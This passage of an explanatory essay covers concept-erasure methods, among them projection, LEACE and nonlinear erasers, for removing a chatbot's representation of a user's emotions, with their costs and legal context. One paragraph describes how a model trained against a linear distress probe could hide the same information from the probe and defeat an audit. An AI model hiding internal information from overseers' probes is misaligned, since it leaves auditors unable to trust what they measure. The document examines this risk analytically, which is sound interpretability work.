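A second direction, v = (−0.8, 0.6), is at right angles to u. The reading along v is −1.6 + 0.6 = −1.0 before the projection and −0.64 − 0.36 = −1.0 after it, so removing everything along u leaves the reading along v unchanged.

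This matters for chatbots because Claude's directions for the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's are nearly orthogonal. If u is the direction for "the person speaking is desperate" and v is the direction for "the person I'm answering is desperate", an eraser built from users' own messages would remove u and leave v. But v is more likely to carry the user's desperation while the model writes its answer. Even if the two directions overlapped slightly, with a cosine similarity of 0.1, erasing u would move the reading along v by only 0.2.

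Erasing both sets of directions from every token could remove Claude's sympathy along with its representation of the user's desperation. Claude uses the present-speaker directions for the tone of its own replies, and the other-speaker directions seem to include its reaction to the user.

### What LEACE adds

Projection guards against one probe, but another might still find desperation in a different combination of the same numbers. *LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, a method that guarantees no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess. This holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every class, so the edit only has to give desperate and calm messages the same average activation.

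Many edits would do that, and LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least. For two classes, the formula comes to

r(h) = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where μ is the average activation over all messages, δ is the average for desperate messages minus the average for calm ones, and Σ records how much the numbers in an activation vary and how far they vary together. The fraction estimates how much of δ this activation contains, and the formula subtracts that much.

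Suppose δ = (1, 1), and the two numbers in an activation are uncorrelated with variances of 1 and 9. The second number varies a lot for reasons that have little to do with desperation. Projection along δ still weights the two equally, estimating the amount to subtract as half the first number plus half the second, each measured from its average. LEACE uses 0.9 of the first and 0.1 of the second. Both edits make the averages equal, but the mean squared change is 5.0 for projection and 1.8 for LEACE, so LEACE does less damage to the other information in the activation.

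*MidSteer* (2026) proves that projection and LEACE are equivalent if the activations have a mean of zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. Real activations are far from meeting these conditions. In the two small Qwen models that Khan and colleagues studied, a single component accounted for more than 99% of the variation in activations across emotionally neutral texts.

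*LEACE* erases a concept from a whole model one layer at a time. It fits an eraser to the first layer, applies it, passes the edited activations to the second layer, fits an eraser there, and so on to the last layer. Erasers fitted separately to the original layers may fail when used together, because an edit to one layer changes what every later layer receives.

How much removal harms the model depends on the concept. When *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random directions had no measurable effect. Predicting text depends heavily on grammar, so removing emotion would presumably do less harm. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) found that using LEACE to remove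 syntax from a translation model only slightly worsened word-by-word translation, which doesn't need syntax. No one seems to have published the same test for emotion in a chatbot.

### Encodings that a linear eraser misses

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. For example, desperate messages might have values of +2 and −2 equally often along some direction, while calm messages have a value of 0. Both kinds average 0, so LEACE would remove nothing, but a classifier that squares the value could separate them perfectly. The chatbot's own layers aren't linear, so they could also use the information.

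Newer methods try to close this gap. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that stronger classifiers could still partly recover gender from short biographies after earlier erasers were applied, including nonlinear ones. Their method changes the representation gradually, so they can track how much useful information each step removes. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, report a better trade-off between erasing gender and keeping useful information on the same biographies. They train one network to compress a representation without the unwanted concept, and a second to rebuild the original from the compressed version and the concept. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the compressed version is statistically independent of the concept, no other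 information has been lost.

Actual training may not reach those ideal conditions. Stronger erasure also tends to remove other information, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that the concept became steadily harder to recover as its method kept fewer dimensions. These methods also edit finished representations that another program then classifies, which is much easier than editing representations that a chatbot must then use to write a sensible reply.

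Nonlinear encoding also makes it risky to train a model against a probe. If a company rewards low readings on a linear probe for distress, the model might learn to store the same information in a form the probe can't detect. An auditor with a similar probe would then find nothing, which is worse than having no audit. *LEACE* raises the possibility of such hidden encoding in models trained under erasure constraints and leaves it open.

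### Later layers can work it out again

After the representation of a user's desperation is erased from a model's tenth layer, the eleventh layer still receives activations for words in the message such as "unemployed" or "eviction", and may infer the desperation again from them.

Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, suggest that the effect of switching off emotion features depends heavily on the layer. They used 9,870 texts whose writers had labelled the emotion themselves, which makes the labels better than most in this field. They asked seven open models to complete the phrase "the emotion implied is", split the activations into component features, and switched off the features for the correct emotion. In Gemma-2-9B, this changed fewer than 20% of the answers that had been right when done in the earliest layers, and about 80% when done in the last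 layers.

Later layers may have rebuilt what the early edits removed. The early features may also have carried little of the emotion. The study's own explanation is that emotion information becomes more concentrated in later layers. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) similarly reports that emotion in a model's own writing builds up across layers and doesn't come from isolated components. Either way, an early edit alone won't work. Editing only the last layers isn't a full solution, because earlier layers may already have used the emotion in determining the reply's content.

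The emotions also differed in how easily they could be removed. Fear depended on a few strong features, and switching them off changed the most answers. Disgust was spread over many weak features that were often active alongside those for anger (r = 0.48). Removing a model's representation of a user's anger would therefore probably weaken its representation of disgust too, and an attempt to remove disgust would probably leave some of it in place.

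### Distress, danger and urgency

Desperate messages tend to be urgent, and a useful chatbot has to recognise urgency. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of association forces a choice.

Suppose 80% of desperate messages are urgent, compared with 20% of calm ones. An ideal representation would give every urgent message a reading of 10 and every other message a reading of 0, whether the message is desperate or calm. Desperate messages would then average 8 and calm ones 2, so a linear classifier could still tell them apart better than chance. LEACE has to make these averages equal. It can flatten the urgency reading, which would be bad for someone with a court deadline. Otherwise, desperate messages must get lower readings than equally urgent calm ones, and anyone who knows how urgent a message is can use that difference to detect desperation.

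With these percentages, even after a perfect edit, someone who knew only whether each message was urgent could still rank desperate messages above calm ones with an AUC of 0.80.

He and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, where the permitted task was to diagnose a collapsed lung and the private fact was whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attempt to detect them across all patients did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone. A variant that equalises the averages within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost diagnostic accuracy without revealing much more about the tubes. An equivalent for chatbots would hide differences in desperation among equally urgent messages, but the urgency itself would still reveal some of the desperation.

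The study also shows how a company could overestimate the privacy that LEACE provides. A linear probe is mathematically guaranteed to score at chance on the data used to fit LEACE, so that score is not evidence of privacy. A fair test would use new messages and nonlinear classifiers, and would compare messages of equal urgency.

The same problem probably affected the gender experiment in *LEACE*. Erasing gender from biographies reduced the accuracy of a profession classifier only from 79.3% to 77.3%. It also cut the gap between how often the classifier recognised men's and women's professions from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited biographies, the gap rose to 0.158. Apparently, gender was still readable among people in the same profession, even though it was no longer linearly readable overall.

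### What happened when researchers tried it on emotions

Khan and colleagues ran the most direct erasure test. Removing their emotion directions lowered the models' accuracy on tweets by more than nine points, from about 87%. Guessing would get 50% right, so the models kept about three-quarters of their advantage over guessing. The emotion directions also contained more than half of the direction that best separated positive tweets from negative ones, so a company that removed them to make its model ignore emotion would also make the model worse at sorting reviews.

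That study didn't rerun its emotion probes after the edit, so it can't show whether emotion was still readable from the edited activations. It also didn't measure the model's general ability. It changed only one layer, so later layers could still recover the information.

It may be easier to replace an inferred emotion than to remove it, as with the user identities that Neplenbroek and colleagues studied. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) trained a small module that changes which emotion a model perceives in a text while preserving the meaning. It worked especially well for basic emotions. A company might use a tool like this to make its chatbot treat every user as calm. But that would give the model a false belief about some users, which could be much worse than no belief for a person in danger.

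Steering results also need careful controls. In the games that Lin and colleagues used, random directions moved the models' decisions about as far as emotion directions did. The main difference was that the emotion directions shifted some models' decisions, though inconsistently, in the way emotions tend to shift people's. Khan and colleagues' first version of a pleasant-versus-unpleasant direction affected the models' answers less than the strongest of 50 random directions. After they removed the variation that neutral texts share, it had more effect than any of the 50. If a company steers against desperation and its chatbot behaves differently, the cause may be the disturbance itself rather than the reduced desperation.

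### What removal could cost

The most serious risk is that a chatbot would miss people in danger. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that suppressing all negative emotion representations might produce models that fail to recognise or respond to "genuinely concerning situations". No experiment seems to have measured this for crisis detection, but in their painkiller test the reading for "terrified" rose with the dose, so erasing the representation of fear might remove part of the signal that the user needs an ambulance.

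In the earlier screening example, if erasure lowered the detector's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the company would miss another 150 people a week. These numbers are illustrative, but a company with a legal duty to detect suicidal thoughts would have to measure the actual drop in sensitivity before it erased anything.

A company that edits a model's activations to remove information about the user's emotions could still provide crisis referrals by running a separate distress detector on the original message. But it would then have replaced an inference nobody had asked for with one it built on purpose, and it might be tempted to save the detector's score.

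Ordinary answers would probably get worse too. A model that couldn't infer that the writer was desperate might open its reply to the eviction message with a cheerful remark about new beginnings, or give twelve suggestions without prioritizing them when the writer can cope with two. Steering Claude away from warm emotions made it harsher. That steering changed the emotion behind Claude's reply, but erasing its representation of the user's emotion could have a similar effect if the two representations overlap.

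Fitting an eraser also requires labels for the attribute to be hidden, as He and colleagues point out. To erase desperation, a company needs messages marked as desperate or calm. If the messages come from real users, the labels are new, sensitive data about those users. The finished eraser also contains a direction for desperation, which anyone with access to the eraser could use as a probe.

### Limiting what happens to the inference

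A company can instead keep the representation as it is and restrict what leaves the model. It can decline to log mood scores, keep them away from advertising, delete transcripts sooner, and give users some control.

| Legal aim | Limits on use | Removing the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep no more personal data than necessary (GDPR) | Save no mood scores and delete transcripts promptly | Adds little, since saved transcripts still reveal distress |
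| No advertising based on profiling with health data (Digital Services Act) | Keep moods and transcripts away from the advertising system | Fails if that system analyses the transcripts itself |
| No harmful manipulation or exploitation (AI Act) | Keep mood out of sales decisions, and compare replies to calm and desperate messages | May lower the risk, but the bans concern what the system does |
| No use of minors' old disclosures (New York's S9051B) | Drop messages from earlier sessions or more than twelve hours old | Fails, since the chatbot could still use the facts disclosed |
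| Keep a voice assistant outside the AI Act's definition of emotion recognition | Don't design or advertise it to respond to mood, and give nobody a reading | Strengthens the provider's case if it works |
| Detect suicidal thoughts (China and twelve US states) | Compatible, if crisis responses are exempt | Could make compliance harder |

Limits on use work better in most rows because the message itself is the main source of risk. A company that erased desperation from its model's activations could still infer it later by running another model over the transcripts, unless it deleted them.

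These limits are weak because they mostly govern data after it leaves the model. A rule against saving mood scores doesn't stop a chatbot that detects desperation from offering a loan in the same reply. To prevent that, the company has to test the replies, and it may need to retrain the model or remove the chatbot's control over loan offers. A separate program could decide who receives an offer, using income and credit history but nothing from the conversation. This is cruder than editing activations, but an outsider can check it.

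A switch marked "Don't infer my mood" would be misleading, because no current method could reliably prevent the inference. But a company can honor "Don't save my mood or use it for offers", and a regulator can verify that it does. A control that lets users correct the inferred mood also looks more feasible than one that removes the inference, given the results on steering toward a stated identity. For example, someone relieved to be leaving a bad flat could tell the chatbot so, and it could stop offering condolences.

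Transcribing a user's speech before it reaches a model keeps the emotion in their voice from the model more reliably than any edit to its activations, though the model could still infer desperation from the words.
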